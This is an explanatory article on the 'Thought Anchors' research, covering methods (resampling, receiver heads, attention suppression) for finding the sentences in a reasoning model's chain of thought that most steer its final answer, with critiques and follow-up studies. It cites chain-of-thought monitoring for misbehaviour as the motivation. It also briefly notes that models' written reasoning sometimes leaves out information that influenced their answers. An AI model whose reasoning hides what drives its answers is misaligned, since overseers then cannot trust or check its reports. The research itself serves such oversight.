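# Thought anchors: which sentences in a language model's reasoning steer its answer

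## Reasoning traces and the claim that a few sentences steer them

A thought anchor is a sentence in a language model's written reasoning that has an outsized effect on the rest of that reasoning and on the final answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, June 2025) introduced the term and argued that a few such sentences steer where the reasoning ends up. According to the paper, most of these sentences state a plan or go back on an earlier step, and few do arithmetic. Paul Bogdan and Uzay Macar were joint first authors, and Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy were joint senior authors. They did the work in MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs people new to AI safety research with mentors.

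Safety researchers already read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but these reasoning traces are long and much of their content is routine. Earlier researchers had found that they could delete or rewrite many of the sentences with little loss of accuracy. The traces are also not always faithful to what produced the answer, since models sometimes leave out information that demonstrably influenced them. If a few sentences have most of the influence on the answer, someone checking a model's reasoning could concentrate on those. In a shorter post, also titled *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan and Macar report that guesses from reading alone often miss the sentences that matter most.

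### How a reasoning model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. A separate step picks one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and then the network runs again on the longer text. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working at length before it answers. This working is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The model processes everything it has written so far, so a wrong sum or a remark like "wait" in the tenth sentence becomes part of the input for the eleventh.

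Because of the random step, the same model can produce different traces and different answers for the same problem. Bogdan and Macar describe the text up to a given sentence as defining a probability distribution over everything that might follow, and any one trace as a single sample from it.

The main example in "Thought Anchors" is the problem of finding how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19. In the trace studied, the model first multiplied five digits by four bits each and got 20. At sentence 13 it proposed converting the number to decimal instead, which led to 19. When the researchers had the model continue again from the same point, it sometimes started with the binary form of the first digit and ended with a wrong answer, and the original trace doesn't show how easily that could have happened.

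Inside the network, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, a head gives a weight to every token up to that point. The weights add up to one, and the head passes information along in proportion to them. Some heads draw mostly on the word just before, while others draw on text much further back. The main model in the study has 48 layers of 40 heads, 1,920 in all. An early sentence affects a much later one through these heads, either directly or by way of the sentences in between.

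### Why the unit is the sentence

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, developed around the single forward pass, in which the network's layers run once to predict the next token. A researcher records the activations (the numbers passed between layers), changes some of them and sees how the prediction changes. This method is of limited use for a reasoning trace. The traces in the study averaged 4,208 tokens, so each took thousands of passes, and every pass depended on the text that earlier ones had produced. A full explanation of the pass that produced the final "19" would probably show only that the model copied the number from a few sentences earlier.

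*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026), the group's follow-up, lists further obstacles. The network is deterministic but the choice of token is random, so no amount of detail about a pass can explain why one token came up and an equally likely one did not. The reasoning also goes through discrete words. Many standard tools calculate how a tiny change in some number would alter the output, but no tiny change turns one word into another. The paper suggests that the trace is to a reasoning model what activations are to a single pass. On that view, researchers should split the trace into intermediate states, change one, and see what follows.

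That requires deciding what counts as one state. Using tokens would require far more sampling than using sentences. Bogdan and Macar estimate that a trace has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens, and the study's own averages work out at about 29 tokens per sentence. Sampling 100 continuations at each of 144 sentences takes 14,400 continuations for one trace, and doing it at every token would take about 420,000. Paragraphs are too large, since a single one can contain a plan, the calculation that carries it out and a doubt about the result. A sentence usually expresses one proposition. Bogdan and colleagues note that sentences also often coincide with the steps a language model picks out when asked to break down a trace.

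Treating the sentence as the unit of analysis is a working assumption, which the authors offer as a reasonable place to start. In some of their results, attention varied less among the tokens of one sentence than between sentences, which would support the choice, but they reported no formal test. Sentences in real traces do not always match single reasoning steps. One sentence in the base-16 trace recalls a power of 16 and then chains two multiplications. Another reads, in full, "So, the number is:".

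### The token-level precursor

Six months earlier, in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) had asked a similar question about single tokens. They proposed that generated text contains "forking tokens", where picking a likely alternative would have made the rest of the text quite different. To look for them, they generated one response and recorded the probable alternatives at each position. They had the model continue many times from each alternative, and used a second language model to extract the final answer from every continuation. This gave a distribution of answers at each position. They then used a statistical model to find where that distribution changed abruptly.

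Bigelow and colleagues ran the analysis on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with seven tasks. Some forks occurred where one would expect. In their illustration, whether the model writes 2021 or 2024 as the current year decides whether it names Queen Elizabeth or King Charles as the British head of state. On one multi-step reasoning question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely until the thirty-fourth token, where the distribution collapsed onto a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Other forks occurred at punctuation marks, or at the choice between "that" and "who". The researchers suggest that forks in such unlikely places might mean that a model has not planned its final response in advance and in effect settles the outcome as it samples each token. They presented the work in April 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference.

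Bogdan and his co-authors acknowledge that their resampling is much like this, but note that they work with sentences and study reasoning models, whose traces are far longer. On hard questions from MMLU, a multi-subject exam for language models, a reasoning version of Llama 3.3 70B wrote about ten times as many sentences as the ordinary version did when told to think step by step. A model has many chances to catch its own mistakes in a trace that long, so a mistake that would have ruined a GPT-3.5 answer may not affect the final answer. The authors also suspected that reasoning models organise their traces around plans more than ordinary models do, but said they had no evidence for it yet.

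Sentences are also much easier than tokens to sort by what they do, and the thesis depends on this. However, sentence-level analysis has lower resolution. When a sentence matters, the analysis can't show whether the whole thought mattered or only a single word in it, and it can't identify a comma as the point where the reasoning forks.

### Two versions of the paper

"Thought Anchors" (June 2025) uses three methods, which it presents as complementary. The first resamples the trace from each sentence and compares the final answers. The second searches for receiver heads, which are attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. The third blocks attention to one sentence at a time to see which later sentences change.

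A substantial revision, under review for ICLR 2026, followed in October 2025. Its abstract puts resampling first and presents the attention heads as supporting evidence. It adds the claim that the links between sentences can predict how difficult a problem is and how sequential or diffuse the reasoning is in different subjects. It also describes the anchors slightly more broadly. The June abstract called them typically planning or backtracking sentences, while the October abstract calls them planning or "uncertainty management" sentences, and the latter category includes expressions of doubt as well as reversals.

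*Thought Anchors* appears never to have been published at a conference or in a journal. Paul C. Bogdan's page on ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning publications, lists only *Thought Branches*, at ICLR 2026. In September 2026, *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) still cited *Thought Anchors* as a preprint.

### Models, problems and sentence categories

For the June experiments, Bogdan and colleagues used DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it by training an existing model, Qwen, on the output of its much larger reasoning model R1. They ran the model ten times on each of 1,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics questions. They then chose ten hard problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each, they took one trace that ended in the right answer and one that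 ended in a wrong one, giving 20 traces that averaged 144.2 sentences. They left out the part of each trace after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer.

Choosing problems this way makes sense, because replacing a sentence can hardly change the outcome if a model always succeeds or always fails. But it limits the evidence to problems where the result was uncertain and a single sentence was most able to change it. On a problem that the model solves 99 times in 100, there may be no anchors, or at least none detectable from the answer. The sample is also narrow, since all of its nearly 2,900 sentences come from ten mathematics problems.

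Thought Anchors repeats part of its analysis on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, using the same ten problems. The repeat covers resampling and receiver heads but not attention blocking. It is a useful check that the results are not peculiar to Qwen, but a weaker check on whether they hold for reasoning models in general, because both models learned to reason from R1's output and may have picked up the same habits.

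To compare kinds of sentence, the authors adapted a scheme by Constantin Venhoff and colleagues and arrived at eight categories. They illustrate them with a simple problem, the area of a circle whose radius is 5 cm:

| Category | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | Restates or parses the problem | "I need to find the area of a circle" |
| Plan generation | States or chooses what to do next | "I'll solve this by applying the area formula." |
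| Fact retrieval | Recalls a fact, formula or detail | "The formula for the area of a circle is A = πr²." |
| Active computation | Calculates or manipulates expressions | "Substituting r = 5: A = π × 5² = 25π." |
| Uncertainty management | Expresses doubt, re-evaluates or backtracks | "Wait, I made a mistake earlier." |
| Result consolidation | Gathers or summarises results | "So the area is 25π square cm" |
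| Self checking | Verifies an earlier step | "Let me verify: πr² = π × 5² = 25π. Correct." |
| Final answer emission | States the final answer | "Therefore, the answer is" |

Active computation was the most common category, at 32.7% of sentences. Fact retrieval made up 20.1%, plan generation 15.5% and uncertainty management 14.0%. The thesis focuses on plan generation and uncertainty management, which together account for just under 30% of sentences, too many for all of them to be anchors. The claim is that most anchors are of these two kinds, which can be true even if many plans and expressions of doubt have no effect.

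OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled the sentences. Given the problem and the whole trace, split into numbered sentences, it identified each sentence's function and the earlier sentences it relied on. To check the labels, the authors trained a simple classifier to predict them from the reasoning model's last-layer activations. The classifier's macro-F1 score, which counts every category equally, was 0.71 out of a perfect 1, and it recognised 79% of the uncertainty-management sentences. So the labels correspond to something inside the model, but that could still be fairly superficial, because a sentence that opens with "wait" is easy to recognise whatever its role in the argument.

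Some labels in the base-16 trace are debatable. Sentence 13, which proposes converting to decimal, is labeled plan generation, but it opens with "Alternatively, maybe", and the instructions to GPT-4o put alternative plans under uncertainty management. This matters little to the thesis, which names both categories. The label on sentence 66 is a bigger problem. That sentence, "Ah, perhaps because leading zeros are not counted", is also labeled plan generation, but it explains why the first answer was wrong and proposes no plan. If many of the influential "planning" sentences are insights like this one, a broader class of sentences steers the trace than the word "planning" suggests.

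## Measuring a sentence's effect by resampling

### Stopping the model early

One way to find out whether a sentence mattered is to stop the model just before and just after it and compare the answers. Bogdan and colleagues began with this method, which earlier researchers had used to study faithfulness. They cut the trace off after each sentence, added "Therefore, the final answer is" and an open answer box, and had the model fill in the box 100 times. This gave them a distribution of answers for each cut. A sentence's forced-answer importance is the difference between the distributions before and after it.

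The paper measures the difference between the two answer distributions, p and q, with the KL divergence, KL[p || q] = Σ p(a) ln(p(a)/q(a)), summed over all answers a. It is zero when p and q are the same, and it grows as p puts more weight on answers that are rare under q. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

Active computation scored highest, which is not surprising. A model that has to answer at once can use only what it has already worked out, and a calculation usually supplies the answer. But suppose one sentence picks a method and the next twenty carry it out. If the researchers interrupt the model right after it picks the method, it has no result yet, so it answers about as badly as before and the sentence scores close to zero. A calculation twenty sentences later gets the high score, even though the model was more or less bound to do it once it had picked the method.

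Forced answering is better suited to finding when a model reaches its answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities a model gave to possible answers after each step. Across several model families, they found a sharp change from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer, often within a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Later steps left the answer's probability unchanged, and ending the reasoning at the change shortened traces by up to 55% with negligible effect on performance. So a single step often stands out on this measure too, but it may come long after the sentence that steered the model toward that answer.

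### Letting the model write on

To measure a sentence's counterfactual importance, Bogdan and his co-authors sampled 100 rollouts from the point just before it. In each, the model wrote a new sentence there and continued to a final answer. They sampled another 100 from the point just after the original sentence, so all of these contained it. The second batch also serves as the first batch for the next sentence, so 100 rollouts per sentence are enough. Because every rollout continues to a final answer, a plan's measured importance includes the effect of the calculations that follow from it.

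The KL divergence between the answers in the two batches is what the authors call resampling importance. Its weakness is that the new sentence is often the old one again in slightly different words, and a rollout like that shows nothing about what would have happened without the sentence. They therefore added a filter. A small embedding model turned each sentence into a list of 384 numbers, arranged so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The authors then kept only the rollouts in which the cosine similarity between the old sentence and the new one, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, was below 0.8. That was the median for such pairs, so about half of all replacements count as different in meaning. Counterfactual importance is then

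KL[p(answer | replacement of different meaning) || p(answer | sentence kept)].

Suppose a problem has only two possible answers, one right and one wrong. With the original sentence in place, 80% of rollouts end in the right answer, and with a replacement that has a different meaning, 40% do. The counterfactual importance is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2), or 0.38 nats. Now suppose that half of the replacements repeat the original sentence, and so lead to the right answer 80% of the time. Without the filter, 60% of all the replacement rollouts end in the right answer, and the counterfactual importance falls to 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2), or 0.10 nats.

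"Thought Anchors" warns of the reverse in its appendix, that the unfiltered measure may overestimate the importance of sentences that keep coming back in similar form. The convexity of the KL divergence rules this out if the repeats lead to the same answers as the original, because the unfiltered figure is then at most (1 − r) times the filtered one, where r is the share of replacements that are repeats. An overestimate could still occur if sentences that the embedding model rates as similar lead to different answers, for instance because one has a wrong digit, or if the estimates are noisy.

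The unfiltered measure is also better for finding places where the trace could easily have gone another way. A sentence that the model writes in 95 of 100 rollouts can have high counterfactual importance because of the five rollouts in which the model wrote something else. The answer depends on that sentence, but the model was almost certain to write it. Neither measure has a sign, so a sentence that makes the correct answer more likely can score the same as one that makes it less likely. Plots of accuracy along the trace are therefore useful alongside the KL figures.

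### Sentence 13 in the base-16 problem

The base-16 problem shows how much the results of forced answering and resampling can differ. The model's first answer, 20, is one too many because it counts the leading zero in 0110, the four-bit form of the first digit, 6. The share of rollouts that ended in the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, as the model counted digits, multiplied and settled on 20. The share rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model proposed converting the number to decimal, although accuracy under forced answering was zero at that point. No other sentence in the trace had higher counterfactual importance.

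The model reached the decimal value, 419,430, in sentence 32. It then noted that this lies between 2^18 and 2^19 and concluded in sentence 41 that the number has 19 binary digits. A model stopped at sentence 13 had done none of this, and the only answer in its text was 20.

In sentence 12 the model had already written that a leading zero might affect the count, which was the right objection, but accuracy was still falling at that point. The objection did not help until the model chose a method that would settle it. Bogdan and colleagues list five of the sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13, and two of them led to the right answer. One proposed converting the number to decimal, as the original did, and the other proposed converting it "step by step". One of the three that failed proposed converting the first few digits to binary, so it mattered which plan the model picked.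 Five examples are too few to estimate how often the replacements succeed.

### Which kinds of sentence score highest

Across the 20 traces in the June 2025 version, plan generation and uncertainty management had higher average counterfactual importance than fact retrieval and active computation. Problem setup, which is rare and comes near the beginning of a trace, scored moderately high. Self-checking scored lower, and statements of the final answer scored lowest. In a repeat with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, plan generation and uncertainty management again scored higher than active computation and fact retrieval.

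Position could explain part of this. A sentence near the start has most of the trace after it, while little is left to change by the time the model states its answer. The paper plots each category's importance against its average position, which lets readers see the problem but does not correct for it.

What the model writes in place of a sentence also depends on the sentence's category. Replacements for planning sentences often belonged to another category. Replacements for expressions of doubt usually expressed doubt too, though often with a different meaning. A high score for an uncertainty-management sentence is therefore mostly evidence that the particular doubt mattered, and weaker evidence about what happens when the model expresses no doubt. Calculations tended to come back nearly unchanged, which leaves fewer different replacements to average over. The authors warn that their estimates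 become unreliable with fewer than about ten different replacements, which is likely to happen often for calculations.

### Effects on later sentences

The researchers also used the same rollouts to measure how one sentence affects another. For a given later sentence, they counted how often a similar sentence (again a cosine similarity of 0.8) appeared in rollouts that kept the earlier sentence and in rollouts that replaced it. The difference between the two rates is the earlier sentence's effect on the later one, which is negative when the earlier sentence makes the later one less likely. The paper's formula counts only replacements with a different meaning, but the pseudocode in the appendix leaves out that filter.

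One example is a problem that asks how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. In sentence 12, the model planned to count the 4s in the units place. This raised the probability of a sentence like sentence 16, "Starting with the 4's", by 0.39.

The same trace shows that a sentence can strongly affect the text that follows without affecting the answer. The model counted 48 fours in the units place where there are 49, and got a difference of 89 instead of 90. It then remarked that this seemed quite large. That remark raised by 0.32 the chance that the model would go through its steps again, and it did, but its final answer was still wrong.

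### Whether a few sentences dominate

These averages show that some kinds of sentence matter more than others, but not that a few sentences dominate. Planning could have a high average because one plan in twenty decides the answer, or because all twenty matter a little. Telling these apart requires looking at how importance is distributed within single traces, where noise becomes a serious problem. In the invented example above, suppose that only ten replacements differ in meaning. Four right answers out of ten give 0.38 nats, three give 0.58 and five give 0.22, so a single rollout can change the figure by about half. And because the KL divergence is never negative, noise gives even a sentence with no effect a positive score, so a trace of 144 sentences would have some peaks by chance. According to Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Eric Bigelow and colleagues, who had done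 the token-level work on forking paths, later showed that much of the apparent variation from token to token in such estimates is sampling noise.

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on 180 mathematics problems, mostly with thinking mode switched off, and sampled 50 rollouts at every step. They measured how much each step changed the probability that the model would end up with its original answer. This measure doesn't filter out resamples that repeat the original step, so it is closer to resampling importance than to counterfactual importance. Testing each step separately gave many false positives, so they modelled the probability as constant except for occasional jumps. They called a step consequential only if they were 95% confident that it moved the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

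Such steps turned out to be relatively rare, which is the best support so far for the idea that a few steps have most of the influence on the answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and nothing changed. Later it wrote "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", found a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%. Both steps express doubt, and a reader couldn't tell from their wording which one mattered.

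The results by category only partly fit the thesis. With thinking mode on, uncertainty management and active computation were the steps most often consequential in correct responses. In incorrect responses, it was the statement of the final answer, the category that scored lowest in Thought Anchors. Planning did not rank first in either group. Computation may have ranked high because Du's team split the text at blank lines, so one step could contain both a plan and the calculation that follows. The missing filter does not explain the high ranking, because repeats should have lowered computation's figures more than those of other categories. The thinking-mode results also come from a single small model, with 1.7 billion parameters.

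Du and colleagues also show that the share of responses with a consequential step depends on the choice of problems. Almost every response to questions from AIME, a hard American school competition, had at least one such step. Fewer responses did on two easier collections, one of them a sample from MATH, the source of the problems in Thought Anchors. Bogdan's team had deliberately picked problems with uncertain outcomes. With thinking mode on, 61% of the small model's responses were more likely than not to reach the right answer at every point from the first step to the last, which left little room for any one sentence to change the answer.

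Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues at Apple (2026) tracked the chance of success along each trace in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, using 128 samples at each point. They looked at correct traces from AIME 2024, on problems that the model did not always solve. Depending on the model, 36% to 62% of the traces had a sharp rise over a short stretch of text. The researchers take this to mean that most of the difficulty lies in a few key steps. That seems right for the traces with such a rise, but for four of the six models, fewer than half the traces had one. Sharp falls, where the model took an approach that usually failed, occurred in 5% to 41% of traces. In up to 20% of traces, the chance of success stayed near zero until the very end, which the researchers attribute mainly to lucky guesses.

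The rises often came from deductions or calculations rather than plans or doubts. In a problem about a box, the chance of success rose when the model deduced that two of the sides had to be equal, and again when it found the root of a cubic equation. The last jump came from a simple piece of arithmetic that the model tended to get wrong, although it had just done harder sums reliably. Bachmann and colleagues say that they were looking for insights specific to the task, whereas the thought-anchors work covered more general moves such as backtracking. Even so, their examples count against the idea that calculation merely carries out decisions made elsewhere, because a calculation that the model often gets wrong can be a turning point.

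Bulut compared continuing a partial trace with starting over, given the same total number of tokens. He ran two small models on 89 MATH problems and looked for points where continuing succeeded at least 75% of the time and beat a fresh start by at least 50 percentage points. Only one of the 178 combinations of model and problem had such a point and could not be solved by a moderately longer fresh attempt. Continuing won all nine of the closely matched comparisons, by a median of 31 points, so the partial traces helped, mostly by saving effort. His continuations had only 1,024 tokens for reasoning, while those in Thought Anchors ran to a final answer, so the two studies don't contradict each other. A sentence can steer its trace even if the model would have reached the same answer by starting over.

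### Cheaper substitutes

Resampling every sentence of a trace takes too many rollouts for routine monitoring. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues propose a method that samples no new text. They estimate how much each part of a trace contributes to the probability of the parts that follow, and the number of forward passes grows linearly with the number of parts. This takes far less compute than resampling, but it explains the text the model wrote and leaves out other directions the model might have taken.

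Other researchers try to predict a sentence's importance from the model's activations using a probe, a small classifier trained for the purpose. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reports that probes can reliably identify the important sentences with a tiny fraction of the compute that resampling takes. The paper also argues that if probes can do this, the resampling scores reflect the model's computation and are not artifacts of the measurement.

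Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, found much the same using a different definition. They called a step important if the model could no longer reach the right answer without it. In five reasoning models, probes used the activations at a step, before the model had written anything further, to separate important steps from removable ones. They were at least 80% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given only the text, reached at most 60%.

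On average, the steps that the model needed made up between 18% and 31% of the reasoning up to the answer. But a step can be necessary without steering the answer, such as a multiplication that the model always performs and always gets right. Nikankin and colleagues also found that the importance their probes detected had little to do with a step's category, so such a probe would probably not pick out the same sentences as resampling.

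A good score for a probe can also be misleading. Bulut reconstructed a published result in which a probe predicted, from the first four tokens of a trace, whether the model would succeed. He measured the chance that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure, where 0.5 is guessing. The probe scored 0.849 when he pooled attempts at many problems, but 0.496 when he compared only attempts at the same problem. It had detected how hard the problem was, not how the attempt was going. On 192,315 traces from DeepSeek-R1, he got 0.873 without looking at the trace, by using the success rate of other attempts at the same problem.

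His probes predicted success rather than the importance of sentences, so the result does not apply directly to importance probes. Difficulty could still affect their scores, because hard problems produce more consequential steps and a probe could do fairly well just by detecting that a problem is hard. That would not help it distinguish between two sentences in the same trace. Scoring importance probes only on comparisons within a trace would therefore show whether they detect anything beyond difficulty, and the argument that the resampling scores are real depends on the probes passing that test.

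## What attention shows about important sentences

Resampling can show that a sentence changed the outcome, but not how the model used it. Bogdan and colleagues therefore also studied the attention heads, which carry information from earlier sentences to later ones. They examined which sentences the heads focus on, and how the model's predictions changed when they blocked attention to a given sentence. Both methods analyse the existing trace without sampling new text.

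### Finding receiver heads

For a trace of average length, each head produces nearly nine million attention weights. Bogdan and colleagues averaged the weights between each pair of sentences, producing a matrix with a row and a column for each sentence. If a later sentence has ten tokens and an earlier one has five, the fifty weights between them become one number. They then scored each sentence by the average attention it gets from sentences at least four later. They left out closer sentences because heads often attend to whatever came just before, whether or not it is important.

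This gives every head a list of scores, one per sentence. To find the heads that favour a few sentences, the researchers calculated the kurtosis of each list, which measures how much a distribution is dominated by extreme values. For n scores xᵢ with mean x̄, it is

K = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)⁴ / [(1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]².

A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. The kurtosis is about 98 if one sentence in 100 gets all of a head's attention, and about 8 if ten sentences share it equally. Receiver heads are those with the highest average kurtosis across the traces.

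There is no natural cut-off for how many heads to include. "Thought Anchors" used the top 16 to compare sentence categories in Qwen, the top 32 in the base-16 case study, and the top 64 for Llama, where the larger number made the differences between categories more pronounced. The same categories ranked highest either way.

Heads with high kurtosis on half of the problems also tended to have high kurtosis on the other half (r = .67), so being a receiver head is a fairly stable property. The top 16 heads also tended to attend more to the same sentences, with an average correlation of .60 between their scores. But the average correlation for random heads was .45, so much of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads. Some sentences attract attention from heads in general, perhaps because of their position or length.

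In both models, planning, uncertainty-management and self-checking sentences got more attention from receiver heads than fact retrieval and active computation did. This matches the resampling results for planning and uncertainty management, but not for self-checking, which had low counterfactual importance, probably because most checks confirm what the model already had. In the base-16 trace, sentence 46 ("Wait, let me check my calculations again") gets high attention and opens a block of thirteen sentences in which the model redoes the conversion to decimal and gets the same number. Later sentences depend on the fact that a check is under way, even if the check changes nothing. Receiver heads therefore seem to pick out sentences that organise the text, and only some of those determine the answer.

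Averaging over tokens may also favour short sentences. If a head puts most of its weight on one token, that token raises the average four times as much in a five-token sentence as in a twenty-token one. Plans and doubts are often short ("Let me compute each term:"), while calculations can run to dozens of tokens.

Other researchers have found similar patterns in related models. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of how to stop others from training models on a reasoning model's traces, used receiver heads to find anchors in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. Many of these anchors were planning or self-reflective sentences. However, the study identified anchors by their high attention, so its results are evidence of which sentences attract attention, not whether those sentences matter. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) examined attention from the final answer back to the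 trace in distilled R1 models and found heads that consistently followed the reasoning, including its self-reflective steps.

It is less clear whether reasoning training produces this behaviour. Bogdan's team gave the same traces to a base version of Qwen-14B, which had not had the reasoning training. The most attended sentences got 1.8 times as much attention from the top 16 heads in the reasoning model as in the base model. The team did not find this difference with Llama-8B, and they call their conclusion "somewhat tenuous". *Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* (2026) compared a reasoning model with Gemma-3-4B-IT, an ordinary instruction-following model from Google. Both had similar numbers of receiver heads, but in different layers.

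That comparison also found that kurtosis depends on how one splits the text into sentences and on how long the trace is. When one sentence gets all the attention, the formula gives a kurtosis of about 98 for a trace of 100 sentences and about 198 for a trace of 200. A model that writes longer traces can therefore seem to have more sharply focused heads. Bogdan's comparison with the base model avoided this problem because both models processed the same text.

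### Removing receiver heads

A head can give a sentence a lot of weight and still pass on little that affects the output. To test whether receiver heads matter for reasoning, Bogdan and colleagues switched them off (ablation). They chose 32 MATH problems that the Qwen model solved between 10% and 90% of the time, and ran it 16 times on each. For comparison, they switched off the same number of other heads in each layer. They had to match by layer because Qwen's receiver heads are more common in late layers, where removing any head might have a different effect than it would in an early layer.

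With all heads working, accuracy was 64.1%. Removing 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference. The results for larger numbers were:

| Heads removed (of 1,920) | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without control heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

When the researchers removed 512 heads, the gap of nearly ten points was statistically significant (p = .02). It remained about as large when they left out responses that ran out of space before giving an answer. In some late layers, more than half of the heads counted as receiver heads, which left too few others to serve as controls. The researchers used the heads with the lowest kurtosis in those layers as controls, so some heads were in both groups. If anything, that overlap should have made the gap smaller.

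So heads with high kurtosis seem to matter somewhat more than others, but removing the control heads already lowered accuracy by 27 points, about three quarters of the 36-point drop from removing the receiver heads. The experiment removed 512 heads, which is more than a quarter of the model's heads and far more than the 16 used to compare sentence categories, so it doesn't show that those 16 are important. It also doesn't show that accuracy fell because the model lost access to its anchors, since heads that concentrate on a few sentences may have other functions too.

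### Blocking attention to one sentence

Receiver heads show which sentences get attention from the rest of the trace as a whole. To find links between particular sentences, Bogdan and colleagues used attention suppression. They ran the model over the finished trace and recorded its next-token probabilities at every position. Then they ran it again while blocking all later attention to one sentence, in every head and layer. At each later token, they calculated the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, and they averaged the results within each later sentence. A high value means the model's predictions for that later sentence depended on the blocked one. Each run with a blocked sentence measures that sentence's effects on all later ones, so a trace of 144 sentences needs about 144 runs, plus one with nothing blocked.

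Blocking attention to a sentence is meant to measure its direct effects, whereas resampling measures its total effect. Suppose the researchers resample sentence 13 of the base-16 trace, the proposal to convert to decimal. Many rollouts then continue differently, and all the resulting changes count toward the sentence's effect. If they block attention to sentence 13, the following text stays the same. The model can still attend to "So, to convert 66666₁₆ to decimal, I can expand it as follows" in sentence 15 and the full sum in sentence 19, so it can predict the later multiplications without sentence 13. A sentence can therefore have a large total effect but only small direct effects.

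The effect is only approximately direct, though. The wording of the sentences in between stays fixed, but the model processes them without access to the blocked sentence, which can change the information they carry to later sentences.

"Thought Anchors" also acknowledges a more basic weakness of suppression, which puts the model in a state it never met in training, where it could always attend to the earlier text. Blocking attention to the sum in sentence 19, for instance, leaves the next sentence, "Let me compute each term:", referring to terms the model can no longer see. Its predictions may change because it lacks information it would have used, or because the input no longer makes sense, and the KL divergence can't distinguish between the two. Resampling avoids the problem because the model always continues from text it could have written itself, with all of that text available.

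### Self-correction in the base-16 trace

Receiver heads divide the base-16 trace into blocks in which the model sets up the conversion to decimal, carries it out, works out the number of binary digits, notes that 19 conflicts with its earlier answer of 20, and rechecks both steps. Many sentences that get high attention open one of these blocks. Bogdan and Macar give sentences 20, 34, 42, 46, 59 and 64 as examples.

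Suppression adds links between distant sentences. The authors looked for local maxima in the matrix of effects, meaning places where the effect was larger than at neighbouring positions, and described five of them. Three form a pattern of self-correction:

- **12 to 43.** In sentence 12 the model decides to check its answer of 20, by converting the number or by looking for a leading zero. Sentence 43 gives the conflicting result, 19.
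- **43 to 65.** In sentence 65, after rechecking its arithmetic, the model asks why there is a difference.
- **12 to 66.** Sentence 66 suggests the reason, that leading zeros do not count.

The other two links both start at sentence 32, where the model first reaches 419,430. One runs to sentence 46, where the model decides to check its work, and the other to sentence 59, where it confirms the number. Bogdan and colleagues take these patterns as tentative evidence of a circuit in the written reasoning, in which a conflict between two conclusions leads the model to resolve it.

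If this is right, the objection about leading zeros in sentence 12 helped because the model came back to it 54 sentences later, once it had a second answer to compare with the first. But sentences 12 and 66 both mention leading zeros, and blocking sentence 12 would make those words harder to predict even if the model was only repeating a phrase. *Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, which applied the methods to legal reasoning, raises the same possibility for some of its long-range links. Repeated words are a less likely explanation for the other four links, where the two sentences share few or no words.

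The trace is also messier than the pattern suggests. Two sentences after sentence 66, the model went back to 20, and in sentence 71 it wrote, "So, which is correct?" The rollouts did not all end in the right answer until after sentence 73. The 74 sentences studied also form about 2,700 pairs, and five links chosen from that many can be made to fit an explanation after the fact.

### How far the methods agree

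The June 2025 paper argues that its three methods converge, with a "surprising degree of shared structure". In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues still list the convergence of black-box and white-box methods on the same sentences as a main takeaway. The June paper measured the agreement with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Comparison | Average ρ per trace |
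|---|---|
| Receiver-head score and resampling effect on later sentences | .22 |
| Receiver-head score and suppression effect on later sentences | .19 |
| Suppression and resampling, links between pairs of sentences | .20 |
| The same, only for sentences close together | .34 |

These correlations are weak. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, a correlation of .22 would mean that the two methods rank a random pair of sentences in the same order about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Someone who used receiver heads to find the sentences with the largest effects under resampling would miss many of them.

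*Thought anchors* emphasises that the correlation between receiver-head scores and resampling was consistent. It was positive in 18 of the 20 traces, which is unlikely to be chance. Noise also lowers correlations. If half of the variation in each measure were noise, a true correlation of .44 would appear as .22. Suppression and resampling also shouldn't agree perfectly, because suppression aims to measure direct effects and resampling includes indirect ones. The correlation is higher for nearby sentences, which fits this explanation because there is less text between them through which an indirect effect could pass.

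But the difference between direct and indirect effects does not explain the .19 correlation between receiver heads and suppression. Both methods depend on attention, and blocking a sentence should matter more when the model attends to it heavily, so one would expect closer agreement. The table also compares only effects on later sentences, not on the final answer. A sentence can change a lot of the later text without affecting the answer, as in the page-number problem.

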